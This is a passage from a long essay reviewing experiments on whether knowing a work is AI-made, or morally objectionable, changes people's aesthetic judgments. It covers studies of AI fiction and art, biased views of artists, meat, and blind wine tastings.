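The writers may instead have marked down the first batch because they recognised it as AI, and stopped when they could no longer tell. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the first batch and only 3% of the fine-tuned passages. In the first batch, the higher Pangram's confidence that a passage was AI, the less the writers liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, and all three stylistic features that the researchers measured together accounted for about 25%. The rest could come from flaws that the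 researchers didn't measure or from the writers' suspicion that a passage was AI.

The writers chose the fine-tuned passages more than half the time, although the margin for quality was modest. If they had merely stopped penalising AI, and the passages were equally good, they should have split their choices evenly, so suspicion can't fully explain their preference. Fine-tuning also raised the general readers' opinion of the passages, even though they had never marked down the text that looked like AI.

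The result shows that "AI prose is full of clichés" was a fair criticism of one way of producing it but not of another. It doesn't show that a model can write better than Atwood in her own style, or sustain this quality for a whole novel, because the writers were imitating someone else's voice for $75 a passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues never told readers which passages were AI, so they can't say how many of these choices would have stayed the same if the passages had been labelled.

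The better-rated text also came from training that authors have strong reasons to object to, in which a developer copies everything a living writer has published to imitate that writer. The researchers bought the e-books, but buying a copy is not the same as having permission to train on it. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

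An author who calls such a model theft therefore weakens the charge by also calling its prose worthless, because worthless prose would take few of the author's readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem. They argue that training a model to imitate one author should not count as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. One of their reasons is that readers like the results enough to buy them instead of the author's own books.

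## Telling viewers how image generators are trained

The labelling experiments changed whether people thought an AI had made a work. In *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* (*Cognition*, 2025), Ionela Bara, Richard Ramsey and Emily Cross kept that belief fixed and changed what people knew about how image generators learn. Their study is therefore the most direct test so far of whether moral disapproval affects how a picture looks. They ran three experiments with about 100 participants each, and preregistered all three by recording their plans in advance.

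The first experiment used 20 landscapes and 20 portraits generated by DALL-E 3 in the manner of Joaquín Sorolla, a Spanish painter who died in 1923. Bara's article in Scientific American quotes one of the detailed prompts, which asked for "simple wooden Valencian fishing boats in shallow water", with large white sails and loose brushstrokes. Half the participants saw the pictures without explanation. The other half read a short text explaining that the AI had learned from a large dataset of art images and their descriptions, which included artists' names, and could now make new images from prompts specifying an artist, style or subject.

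Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use AI to produce such art, to earn money or prestige from it, and to label it as conventional art. Separately, they rated how much they appreciated the pictures aesthetically.

The people who had read the text found the art less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from it.

### Conflicting accounts of the aesthetic ratings

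The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether the pictures also became less attractive. In the 2026 Scientific American article, Bara writes that their aesthetic appeal did not change, and concludes that the text had made people think about ethics, not aesthetics. But according to the abstract of *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, people who had read the text found the art less acceptable and less appealing in some contexts, such as when it earned money or counted as art.

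The abstract is hard to interpret because the moral questions were about money and status. People can say whether selling a seascape is acceptable, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the seascape to lose its appeal in the context of a sale. An earlier conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, has the same problem. It reported reduced moral acceptability "regarding gaining financial incentives, prestige, art status, and aesthetic appeal". Aesthetic appeal could be a separate rating that fell, or another of the things people judged morally.

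Neither abstract gives the size of any aesthetic change, and the article doesn't either. The moral drop appears in all three accounts, so it is the safer finding. In her article, the latest and clearest of the three, Bara wrote that appeal did not change. She is unlikely to have written that if appeal had fallen as plainly as moral acceptability, so any aesthetic drop was probably small or uncertain.

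### Disapproving of a picture without liking it less

If Bara's article is right, people who learned how the generators were trained disapproved more of the pictures but found the boats and sails just as attractive. If disapproval always spread to a picture's looks, as in a halo effect, they would have found them less attractive. The result therefore counts against the broad claim that complaints about the look of AI art are really moral complaints.

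The experiment was small, so its result doesn't count very heavily. If the text lowered moral ratings by half a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between people), and each standard deviation of extra disapproval lowered aesthetic ratings by 0.3, the expected aesthetic drop would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 standard deviations. By the usual formula, comparing two groups of 50 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a drop of 0.15 as reliably would take about 700 people in each group. Having each person rate 40 pictures helps a little, but doesn't make up for the small number of people.

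Information about art can also affect people's enjoyment of it in ways unrelated to morality. Darda and Chatterjee (2023), in *The impact of contextual information on aesthetic engagement of artworks*, found that people liked Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings more after reading about both the artist and the technique. If explanations tend to make any picture more engaging, Bara's text could have raised people's enjoyment while their disapproval lowered it, leaving the ratings unchanged. Alternatively, a paragraph of text may have little effect on aesthetic ratings, whatever its content. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* concludes that information about human art increases non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure. Giving the comparison group an equally long text about a morally neutral aspect of the pictures would have helped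 with both problems.

Asking separate questions may also have mattered, because participants who felt uneasy about the training could say so in the moral ratings and then judge the picture on its looks. SHL0MS asked only what made the picture inferior, so the people who replied had no separate place to register disapproval. If separate questions are enough to keep disapproval out of aesthetic ratings, critics can judge fairly when asked carefully, but we would still know little about how they judge unprompted.

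The participants' disapproval was also only a few minutes old. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may have spent three years arguing against them, and would be embarrassed to admire one of their pictures. None of the participants had a comparable reason to want the Sorolla imitations to be bad, so the experiment tested whether mild, new disapproval affects how people judge a picture's looks, not whether people with a stake criticise AI art in bad faith.

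An aesthetic drop would have been ambiguous as well, since the text also showed how mechanical the process is.

### A text that never mentions theft

The text described the training neutrally and didn't mention consent, payment or lost jobs. People still became less approving, so they must have come up with the moral reasons themselves.

We don't know what those reasons were. Some people may have realised that the artists whose work was in the dataset had probably never agreed to its use. Others may have objected on grounds of achievement, thinking that someone who types a sentence about fishing boats hasn't earned any prestige. The larger drop for money and acclaim fits both explanations. The question about labelling the pictures as conventional art isn't purely about the ethics of training either, because someone could think the label misleading even if every artist had been paid generously.

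The effect may also have been weaker because Sorolla died long ago, so nobody could have asked for his consent and he can't lose commissions to generated seascapes. People would probably disapprove more if the pictures imitated a named living illustrator and the text described how her portfolio ended up in the dataset. Those pictures might also look worse to them, even if the imitation Sorollas did not.

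### Prizes, sales and quick associations

In the second experiment, Bara and her co-authors told people that some of the AI art had been exhibited, sold or praised. They expected this to make moral judgments more favourable, because psychologists have found that success can make something seem morally better. The information had no clear effect on those judgments.

This suggests that prestige did little to weaken the objections, but news of the sale might have pushed people in opposite directions. Someone who thinks a generator exploits unpaid artists would object more after a sale, because somebody has profited from it. If the sale reassured other participants, the average would hardly move.

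The third experiment used a go/no-go association task to look for an automatic dislike of AI art. Participants saw Impressionist paintings, some human-made and some AI-generated, alongside pairs of labels such as "AI art" and "good". They had to press a button quickly if the image and labels matched, and do nothing if they didn't. People who automatically think of AI art as bad should do better when "AI art" is paired with "bad" than with "good".

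Bara and colleagues found that participants recognised the human-made paintings better than the AI-generated ones, but did not reliably link either kind of art with good or bad attributes. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the AI label made little difference to judgments of pictures seen for half a second.

Bara concludes that moral resistance to AI art is "something they learn over time", which goes further than the evidence. The first experiment showed that reading a paragraph can increase disapproval within minutes, and the third found no automatic preference, on average, among people who hadn't read any such paragraph, but neither followed anyone over time. The average could also be near zero because committed critics and enthusiasts cancel each other out, as they can in the bias index.

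### Opponents who would not change their minds

Most people in Bara's experiments presumably had no settled view about image generators. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors studied people who did, in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They use "moralise" to mean treating something as a matter of right and wrong rather than of benefits and drawbacks.

The researchers first examined moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were roughly as moralised as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, which many people oppose on moral grounds. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E. But headlines only show how journalists write about AI, and a moralised headline can be enthusiastic about the technology.

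The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that the researchers treat as signs of a moral conviction. They said they would object even if the consequences were good, that a small amount was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong even in places where people accept it. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI-generated art disregarded the risks and benefits, as did most opponents of two of the three other uses.

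People who opposed AI art also tended to oppose AI companions and legal AI, and a statistical model with one underlying attitude fit the answers better than one with a separate concern about each use. A person's moral view of AI art therefore seems to be partly a moral view of AI in general, which makes the general attitude scales used in the labelling experiments somewhat more relevant to ethics than they first appear.

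In the last study, some of the same people did a grading task 75 or 573 days after the survey, and they could use AI for it. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation in the survey used AI 42% less, even when using it would have benefited them. This suggests that these attitudes last and affect what people do.

### Whether ignoring benefits means not reasoning

In an early abstract, the researchers took the single attitude as support for the idea that moral feelings about AI come first and "later rationalizations" follow. They also found that people who moralised AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the study, was blunter about the critics when he introduced Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, complaining that "otherwise smart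 people lose their minds" when anyone praises AI.

If moral opponents of generative AI do use practical arguments that aren't their real reasons, "the pictures are ugly" would be a convenient one. It sounds less preachy than "this is theft", and it appeals to people who don't care how the model was trained. The suspicion that their criticism is motivated therefore deserves to be taken seriously.

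But a person can be unmoved by benefits and still be reasoning. If somebody offered you a stolen bicycle, you might refuse it however well it rode and however low the price, because it belongs to someone else. You would have good reason to change your mind if you learned that the owner had sold it.

Goetze's argument that generators use stolen labour has the same structure. Someone who accepts it has no reason to approve of a generator because it turns out to be useful. A better test of whether such people are reasoning would change the facts that matter to their objection, by asking about a model whose developer had licensed every picture and paid the artists well. An objector who then dropped the complaint about theft would be responding to reasons. If the same person immediately found a new complaint, and another when that was answered, rationalisation would be more plausible. (Even then,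 people can have two good objections, as Goetze does.)

The correlations that suggest a single underlying attitude don't show whether the feeling or the argument came first either. A person who starts from one principle, such as that companies shouldn't use people's work without permission, will apply it to several kinds of AI, so their answers will correlate just as they would if they came from one gut feeling. A general distrust of technology companies could have the same effect. The later abstract doesn't include the claim that moral attitudes emerge first.

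In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that it could be reasonable to oppose AI on deontological grounds, which concern duties or rights rather than consequences. She then asks whether it actually is reasonable, given what is known about AI and about how people moralise things.

A principled objection to AI art is different from a biased perception of it. An illustrator can give a generated landscape 6 out of 7 for beauty and still refuse to buy it, hang it or work for anyone who does. Her refusal would count as opposition in the survey, and improving the landscape wouldn't change it, but her perception of the picture would be accurate. Another viewer might have no moral objection and still mark the same landscape down because machine-made things seem cold.

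In the grading task, people with strong moral views gave up some benefit by not using AI, which suggests that they were sincere. Their refusal doesn't show whether they also thought the AI graded badly. A follow-up study could test this by having participants rate the quality of the AI's grading. The moralisers' principle would have affected their judgment if they rated identical grading lower than everyone else did, but not if they rated it as highly and still refused to use it.

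### Perceived threat and appreciation

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, did ask people to judge both a picture and its maker's effect on society. They recruited 470 Americans and showed about two-thirds of them one of three Midjourney pictures: a woman in the street, a river in fields, or a castle in the clouds. They told some of these viewers that an AI had generated the picture, and others that it was by Mika J. Baker, a fictitious artist. The AI label lowered appreciation from 4.93 to 4.32 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.47.

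The participants then answered questions about whether AI threatened human jobs and wellbeing. Among those who thought an AI had made the picture, people who considered AI a greater threat appreciated the picture less, though the correlation was weak (about −0.25). People who saw Mika J. Baker's name showed no such link, so the participants who considered AI a threat weren't simply harder to please.

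A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that the human label added about 1.1 points of appreciation for someone who scored 6 out of 7 for threat, and almost nothing for someone who scored 3. We would expect this pattern if fear for people's jobs made AI pictures look worse. It differs from the result of Bellaiche and his co-authors, who found no larger label effect among people with strongly negative attitudes to AI.

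However, participants answered the threat questions after judging the picture. Someone who enjoyed it might have felt less threatened by AI as a result, although the label made no difference to average perceived threat. The scale also measured whether people expected harm, not whether they thought anyone had done wrong, so a factory owner could agree that AI will eliminate jobs and still welcome it.

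### Credit without beauty

If people mark AI pictures down because the artist contributed too little, or because the model learned from other people's work, they should rate pictures higher when the model was trained on the artist's own work. Researchers tested something close to this in two studies with 774 people in the UK, describing identical paintings as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist.

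Participants gave the artist more credit, and were more willing to call them the author, when the AI was personalised. But they didn't find the picture more beautiful and were no more willing to call it "true art".

As with Bara's informed viewers, one judgment changed while the judgment of the picture apparently did not. People seem able to change their view of an achievement without changing their view of what they see. This is reassuring about their fairness, although Zhang's students rated pictures higher for aesthetic value when they thought the AI had worked harder on them.

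The studies were about credit, so they are weaker evidence about consent. Personalised generators normally start from a general model trained on millions of other people's pictures, and a participant who knew this could object equally to personalised and general generators. If the description did ease people's worries about copying, those worries don't seem to be what lowered the beauty ratings.

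### The experiment still missing

None of these studies varied the alleged wrong by itself. An experiment that did would show everyone the same generated picture, with the same explanation of how the model works. A third of the viewers would read that the company had licensed every training picture and paid the artists, and another third that it had copied the pictures without asking. The rest would read an equally long passage about the company's computers. Everyone would then have the same beliefs about the effort and skill involved, so only the ethics would differ. A second version could describe what happened to the artists' jobs.

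Some viewers would have to rate the picture before anyone asked them a moral question, to test whether disapproval affects aesthetic ratings when viewers have no other way to express it. The researchers would also need to check that people believed what they were told about licensing, since committed opponents might not. About 700 viewers in each group would be enough to detect an aesthetic effect as small as 0.15. Including many working illustrators would show whether people who could lose work to image generators react more strongly.

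The researchers could also have specialists who don't know the story map the faults in a picture, then ask viewers to mark every fault they see. If viewers who had read about copying marked more of the real faults than other viewers did, but no more imaginary ones, their disapproval would have made them look harder. If their extra marks fell on sound parts of the picture, these viewers would be making the same kind of mistake as the people who found fault with Monet's reflections.

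## Artists with bad reputations and meat from factory farms

Psychologists have also tested the effect of moral disapproval on judgments of things other than AI art. They have told viewers that a painter was cruel, or diners that an animal had suffered, without changing the painting or the meat. If disapproval lowers ratings of quality in these cases, it could also lower ratings of AI art.

### Paintings by people who did terrible things

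In *Separating art from the artist*, Kaube, Eiserbeck and Abdel Rahman (2023) asked 32 people with no training in art to rate 32 little-known paintings. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how moving it was and how good it was. Then they looked at the paintings again while listening to a recorded sentence about each artist. Half the sentences were neutral and half described something bad the artist had done. None mentioned style, ability or reputation. The researchers varied the pairings, so a painting had a "bad" artist for some people and a "neutral" one for others. After hearing every sentence seven times, people rated the paintings again.

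They now liked the paintings by "bad" artists 0.36 points less than the others but found them 0.40 points more moving. The gap in quality ratings was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. People seemed able to dislike a painting because of its artist and still judge its quality fairly.

Kaube and Abdel Rahman (2024) overturned that conclusion in *Art perception is affected by negative knowledge about famous and unknown artists*, which reports two more experiments, this time with named artists. They chose eight famous painters and invented an unknown counterpart for each, such as Santino Martí for Salvador Dalí. The biographical information came from the famous painter's life but was worded to fit either name. For example, an artist had abused a woman in one version and lived with her in the other. The paintings were actually by other artists with similar styles, so that participants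 wouldn't judge famous pictures they already knew.

The next table shows how much lower people rated paintings by "bad" artists than paintings by "neutral" ones.

| | 2023, laboratory | 2024, online | 2024, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 |
| Drop in liking | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Drop in quality | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.39 |

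In both of the later experiments, quality ratings fell about half as much as liking. Kaube and Abdel Rahman suggest that the results differed from those of the 2023 experiment because the artists were named, and people find it easier to be detached about someone anonymous. That may be right, but chance could also explain the difference. Quality ratings fell in the 2023 experiment too, and a gap as small as that between 0.13 and 0.26 would often arise by chance. The same modest effect may have been present in all three experiments, with the first too small to detect it.

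Ratings fell for both Dalí and Martí, so fame gave no detectable protection. With so few participants, though, fame could still have a large effect. In the online experiment, the margin of error for fame's effect on the drop in liking ran from −0.81 to +0.90 points, a range wider than the drop itself.

People may also have lowered their ratings deliberately. They had rated the same paintings before hearing the stories, so some could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Kaube and Abdel Rahman asked them afterwards whether they had answered spontaneously, tried to ignore the stories or tried to use them, but left the answers out of the analysis. Someone who tried to use the stories might have marked a painting down without thinking it looked any worse.

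A story about abuse upsets viewers as well as making the artist look bad, and upset viewers might rate anything lower. Chituc, Bloom and Crockett (2020) controlled for this in a conference poster, *The Moral Devaluation of Art*, by including artists who had suffered a wrong. In one biography, the artist drove drunk and killed himself and a young girl. In another, a drunk driver killed the artist and the girl. In a third, the artist travelled across the western United States. The 159 participants rated the culprits' paintings lower on liking, quality and interest than the victims' or the travellers', and rated the victims' paintings no lower than the travellers'. The victim's story is about as sad as the culprit's, so sadness doesn't explain the culprits' lower ratings.

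We don't know how disapproval of an artist affects people's judgment of a painting. In another study, Chituc and colleagues had 84 students press the space bar whenever they thought about the artist's biography while looking at a picture. The students pressed it no more often for immoral artists, which counts against the idea that unpleasant thoughts about the artist kept interrupting their enjoyment.

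### What the brain recordings show

In their laboratory experiments, Kaube and her co-authors also recorded electrical activity from people's scalps, which is a good way to tell when the brain starts to respond differently to two kinds of picture. In both studies, paintings by "bad" artists produced a stronger response roughly a quarter to a third of a second after they appeared. Researchers associate this response with quick emotional reactions. A later response, associated with slower and more deliberate evaluation, did not differ.

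The 2024 experiment also found a difference much earlier, between 110 and 160 milliseconds, when the brain processes basic features such as edges and contrast. In a press release from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, Abdel Rahman concluded that the image is "not only evaluated differently, but also perceived differently".

The recordings make it unlikely that people looked at the paintings neutrally and remembered the artist only when choosing a rating. But the recordings don't show that the colours looked duller or the drawing clumsier. The earliest response also grows when people pay more attention, and Kaube and Abdel Rahman accept that attention may explain their result. A viewer who recognises the painting by the man who beat women may just look at it more closely.

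The early difference also fits the quality ratings poorly, because it was reliable only for famous artists, yet people gave lower ratings to the unknown ones too. The researchers also recorded brain activity while people were rating how much they liked the paintings, not how good they were. A more direct test of perception would be to ask people to adjust a patch of colour until it matched the sky in a painting. If they chose a duller blue when they thought a cruel man had made the painting, disapproval would have changed what they saw.

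### Wine from a generous winery

A good reputation can help a product in the same way. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Chernev and Blair (2015) gave 56 people on an executive course the same red wine to taste. Everyone read a description of the winery, and half also read that it gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. Those who read about the donations rated the taste 5.07 out of 9 on average, and the others rated it 4.36.

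The effect of the donations seemed to be limited to people who said they knew little about wine. This result is too weak to support much, because by the published figures both the effect and its link with expertise fall slightly short of the usual two-sided standard for significance. If expertise does protect people from a moral halo, professional illustrators should be less prone to it than the general public when they judge AI pictures.

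The other three experiments are better evidence, partly because they varied the company's motives. In one, 236 people judged how much hair a man had grown from before-and-after photographs. Some had first answered a question about companies that donate because it is right, and others about companies that donate for publicity. The first group saw more growth if the maker of the treatment gave to charity (5.08 against 4.70 out of 7). In the second group, its donations made no significant difference. If people had just taken donations as a sign of a successful company with good products, the motive shouldn't have mattered.

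In the last experiment, all 77 participants read that a software company donated to cancer research, and then judged how much its program sharpened scanned text. Those who read that the company wanted to give something back rated the improvement at 4.62 out of 7, compared with 3.53 among those who read that it wanted good publicity. The motive affected ratings only among people who thought it important for companies to give back to society.

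We would expect this pattern if ethical objections coloured judgments of AI art. It is clearer here than in the labelling experiments, which mostly measured general attitudes to AI.

### The same meat from two farms

*Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat* (Anderson and Barrett, 2016) examined an alleged wrong that, unlike the winery's donations, was part of how the product was made. In the first of three studies, 117 students tasted two identical samples of beef jerky, one described as coming from a farm where the cattle grazed outdoors and the other from a factory farm that confined them indoors. The students thought the "factory-farmed" jerky looked, smelled and tasted worse. They would have paid 22% less for it, and they ate 8% less of it.

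In the second study, 248 passers-by on a university campus each tasted one piece of roast beef. With only one sample each, they had no direct comparison that might have encouraged them to invent a difference. Anderson and Barrett also removed references to organic farming and antibiotics, so that the two farm descriptions differed only in how the animals lived. People still liked the "factory-farmed" beef less. They liked the "humane" beef no more than beef whose description didn't mention animals, so the difference came from the factory-farm description lowering ratings. Adding that factory farming keeps meat affordable didn't significantly improve them.

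For the third study, 114 students tasted ham and rated its flavour in detail. They found the "factory-farmed" ham saltier, greasier and less fresh than the "humane" ham. Saltiness is about as plain a physical property as a food can have, so this looks like disapproval changing the taste itself. But ham with no description tasted just as salty and greasy as the "factory-farmed" ham. Only the "humane" sample differed, so for these two qualities the kinder description seems to have done the work. (The undescribed ham always came first, which makes the comparison less certain.)

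Anderson and Barrett argue that participants weren't just giving the answers that seemed expected, because they also ate less. They think people are unlikely to control how much they eat to make a good impression. But someone who objects to factory farming has a reason to eat less of the meat even if it tastes good. In the campus study, two people refused to try the beef at all after reading about the factory farm. Eating less could be a small boycott, just as an illustrator might refuse to hang a generated landscape that she admits is beautiful.

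People may also have expected the meat to be worse for practical reasons, since farming methods can change it. Grass-fed beef, for example, differs from other beef in fat and vitamins, which is why Anderson and Barrett used the same product throughout. A taster who believes that cramped conditions make meat worse may notice every unpleasant flavour without feeling any moral disapproval. Viewers of AI art can likewise find fault without moral disapproval if they expect a model trained on copied pictures to produce derivative ones.

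### A halo without a motive

The paintings are better evidence of a moral effect than the meat, because there is little reason to think that a man who abuses women paints less well. People still rated his paintings lower for quality. This is a halo effect, which can happen without any wish to reach a particular verdict. The participants had never heard of Santino Martí before the experiment and had no income at stake or public position to defend, so they had little reason to want his painting to be bad.

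An illustrator who calls a generated landscape ugly could be making the same mistake. We would need evidence that she wanted the picture to fail before accusing her of motivated criticism, and a low rating combined with strong disapproval isn't enough. But people may have a different motive for rating art poorly. In Kaube and Abdel Rahman's laboratory experiment, people also rated the "bad" artists' paintings as less interesting. The researchers suggest this may have been a way of showing moral concern, in which case the ratings would reflect what people thought of the artists as well as the paintings.

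Strength of feeling may also explain why Bara's and Kaube's participants reacted differently. Bara's read a neutral account of the training and apparently found the imitation Sorollas as attractive as before, whereas Kaube's heard about abuse and rated the paintings lower.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A painter's private cruelty does not affect how well he paints, but an image generator can produce pictures only because it was trained on other people's work. A critic who marks down a generated picture may therefore be objecting to how it was made.

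Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed call separating a judgment of someone's performance from a judgment of their morals "moral decoupling" (*Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger*, 2013). In one study, 98 people read about a hockey player who won Olympic gold and then turned out to have abused his wife. The more they agreed that the two matters were separate, the higher they rated his performance, but they didn't think the abuse was any less wrong. This separation is harder when the wrong is relevant to the performance. In an example from Chituc and colleagues, a baseball player who cheats on his taxes can still be a great hitter, but taking steroids makes people doubt his hitting.

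Objections to AI training are more like the steroid case. Someone who believes a model owes its skill to copied pictures can't easily admire the skill while condemning the copying. Marking a picture down for how it was made is also easier to defend than marking down a still life because the painter beat his wife.

Researchers have used paintings to test whether an artist's wrongdoing matters more when it relates to the subject of the work, but not whether it matters more when it is part of how the work was made. Chituc and colleagues told people that Dalí had once broken his wife's ribs, and showed them either a painting of a man choking a woman or a still life. They found no evidence that people marked down the violent painting more. Kaube's 2023 study also found no significant difference of this kind.

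*Whose Mind Matters More* (Hawley-Dolan and Young, 2013) gives some idea of how facts about method affect judgments when no moral wrong is involved. The researchers showed 31 students four abstract pictures and said the artist had made each one either on purpose or by accident. The students rated the "accidental" pictures 3.7 out of 7 as good works of art and the "intentional" ones 4.5. Their ratings for how much they liked the pictures were 4.1 and 4.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The story about method therefore affected judgments of quality more than liking, whereas private cruelty affected liking more.

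The AI label's effect is more like that of the story about accidents. In the experiments by Bellaiche, Horton and their colleagues, the label affected ratings of skill, profundity and price roughly two to four times as much as liking. If people felt about AI mainly as they feel about a cruel painter, the label should have reduced liking most. Beliefs about how a picture was made therefore probably matter more to the average viewer than moral dislike does. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked different people different questions, and it provides little evidence about committed opponents.

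The food and charity experiments also complicate testing moral disapproval by telling some viewers that a developer licensed its training pictures. Chernev and Blair studied good deeds unrelated to the product, and warn that the effect might reverse when the good deed is part of the product. Shoppers may suspect that a company has given up some quality to be ethical. Viewers might similarly expect a model trained only on licensed pictures to be less capable. Researchers would have to tell viewers that both models had learned from equally large and varied collections, or lower expectations could hide the benefit of removing the moral objection.

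One recent experiment did attribute bad behaviour to an AI. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played three songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 English speakers who didn't understand the words. They told half the participants that human musicians had made the songs, and the other half that AI models had. Before each song, participants read a description of its maker as moral, immoral or neither. One immoral musician, for example, had bullied young artists who came to him for guidance.

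Listeners rated the music lower after an immoral description than after a neutral one, by about 7 points out of 100 for beauty, 7 for liking and 6 for creativity. Moral descriptions didn't raise ratings. Neither the overall ratings nor the size of the drop differed significantly between music attributed to humans and music attributed to AI models. So disapproval can apparently lower ratings of music that people believe an AI made, although the listeners may have been condemning the people who built the AI.

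Fleckenstein and colleagues didn't include a sad but blameless description, like the artist killed by a drunk driver, so some of the drop may have come from reading something unpleasant. All the immoral descriptions in the main experiment concerned harm or lack of care. The researchers note that plagiarism, which is closer to what artists accuse AI companies of, might affect listeners differently.

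## Wine and violins judged blind

Labels can also raise ratings. People expect an expensive wine, or a violin attributed to the Italian maker Antonio Stradivari (1644–1737), to be good, whereas many expect art labelled as AI to be bad. Wine and violins are therefore the usual comparison for AI art.

Scott Alexander, who ran the AI Art Turing Test, describes an experiment by Geoffrey Lewis and colleagues in *Is Wine Fake?* (2022). They served wine from relabelled bottles, so that drinkers mistook cheap wine for expensive wine or the reverse. Even people who had completed a tasting course judged the wine by the price and prestige of the label.

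### Expensive wine without the price

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports on 17 double-blind tastings in the United States. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew a wine's price, or anything else about it except its colour. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and gave 6,175 ratings of bad, okay, good or great.

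About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. In the researchers' statistical model, if one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained tasters rated the more expensive wine about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Trained tasters rated it about 7 points higher, but that result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger than the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine. Trained tasters also gave lower ratings than untrained tasters to wines under about $26.

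Price and training together explained only about half a percent of the variation in ratings, so neither group's enjoyment followed price closely. Training may have taught some people to enjoy expensive wine, or people with sensitive palates may be more likely to take wine courses. It is similarly unclear whether artists who are good at spotting AI pictures learned to do so through training or already had a good eye.

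### White wine dyed red

In the most famous wine experiment, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001, *The Color of Odors*) gave 54 students a white Bordeaux and a red one. Each student listed words for the wines' smells and noted which wine had each smell more strongly. A week later, the students got their own lists back, in alphabetical order, with a glass of the same white wine and a glass of that wine dyed red. For each word, they again chose the glass that had more of that smell. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red, such as blackcurrant and cherry, rather than those they had used for the white.

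The 54 tasters in a well-known wine experiment were undergraduates studying oenology, the science of wine. A *Guardian* article quoted by Alexander called them experts, and *Visual cues can be deceptive* (Russo, 2024) called them professionals. Nobody asked them whether the wine was red or white, although the popular version of the story says they could not tell the difference and concludes that wine expertise is a sham. Alexander points out that a student who thought neither glass smelled of cherry still had to assign "cherry" to one of them, and the red-looking glass was the obvious choice.

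The paper itself contradicts the popular version of the study. In separate tests, people who smelled wine without seeing it correctly identified it as red or white about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did worse when the colour misled them than when they couldn't see it.

The paper also has a small problem that popular accounts leave out. To check that the dye had no smell, the researchers gave 50 other people sets of three samples and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right 120 times out of 300, and the researchers concluded that people couldn't detect the dye. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and by the usual calculation, a score of 120 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The dye may have been faintly detectable, though that doesn't mean it smelled of cherries.

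Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, repeated the experiment without the forced choice. Their tasters rated the strength of each smell, and still found red-wine smells stronger in a white wine when it had been dyed red. When black glasses hid the colour, the tasters still detected some red-wine smells in the white wine, though more weakly than in a real red. The researchers suggest that the red colour draws attention to smells that are already there.

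Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* describes a 2019 study by Q. J. Wang in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the same wine undyed.

If attention is the explanation, the dye experiments don't show that people invent what they smell. An AI label could likewise make viewers notice a badly drawn hand that they would have overlooked in a picture by a person. The hand would be a real fault, but the comparison with human art would still be unfair. Attention can't explain every reply to SHL0MS, because some critics described faults that the Monet did not have.

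### Inconsistent judges with real skills

Professional judges have trouble giving the same wine the same score twice. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of a contest in which panels of four experts each tasted 30 wines. Unknown to the judges, three of the samples came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges kept their scores for that wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

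According to Alexander, a typical judge's scores for the same wine were about four points apart, on a scale where most wines get between 80 and 100. Alexander also describes a later study in which Hodgson tracked wines entered in three or more competitions. Of the wines that won a gold medal, 84% won nothing in at least one other competition. A wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail in one, so this figure makes the judging look less consistent than it is.

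These judges had no labels to mislead them, so their inconsistency is noise rather than prejudice. The same noise could affect ratings of AI art. A critic who gives a picture 5 one day and 3 the next, after learning that AI made it, might have changed the score anyway. Experiments that ask for a second rating therefore need a comparison group who rate the picture twice without being told anything about it in between.

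Tasters can do other things much better than chance. At the Oxford–Cambridge blind-tasting match in 2017, the top scorers identified the grape variety and country of four wines out of six. People who did well on the reds tended to do well on the whites, and most tasters failed on the same wines, as we would expect if they were using a real skill on questions of varying difficulty. Alexander also cites a study by Bénédicte Pineau and colleagues in which students who couldn't see the colour of the wines ranked them by how much they tasted of berries, and did much better than chance. Experts also tend to call a wine oaky when it contains more of certain compounds from oak.

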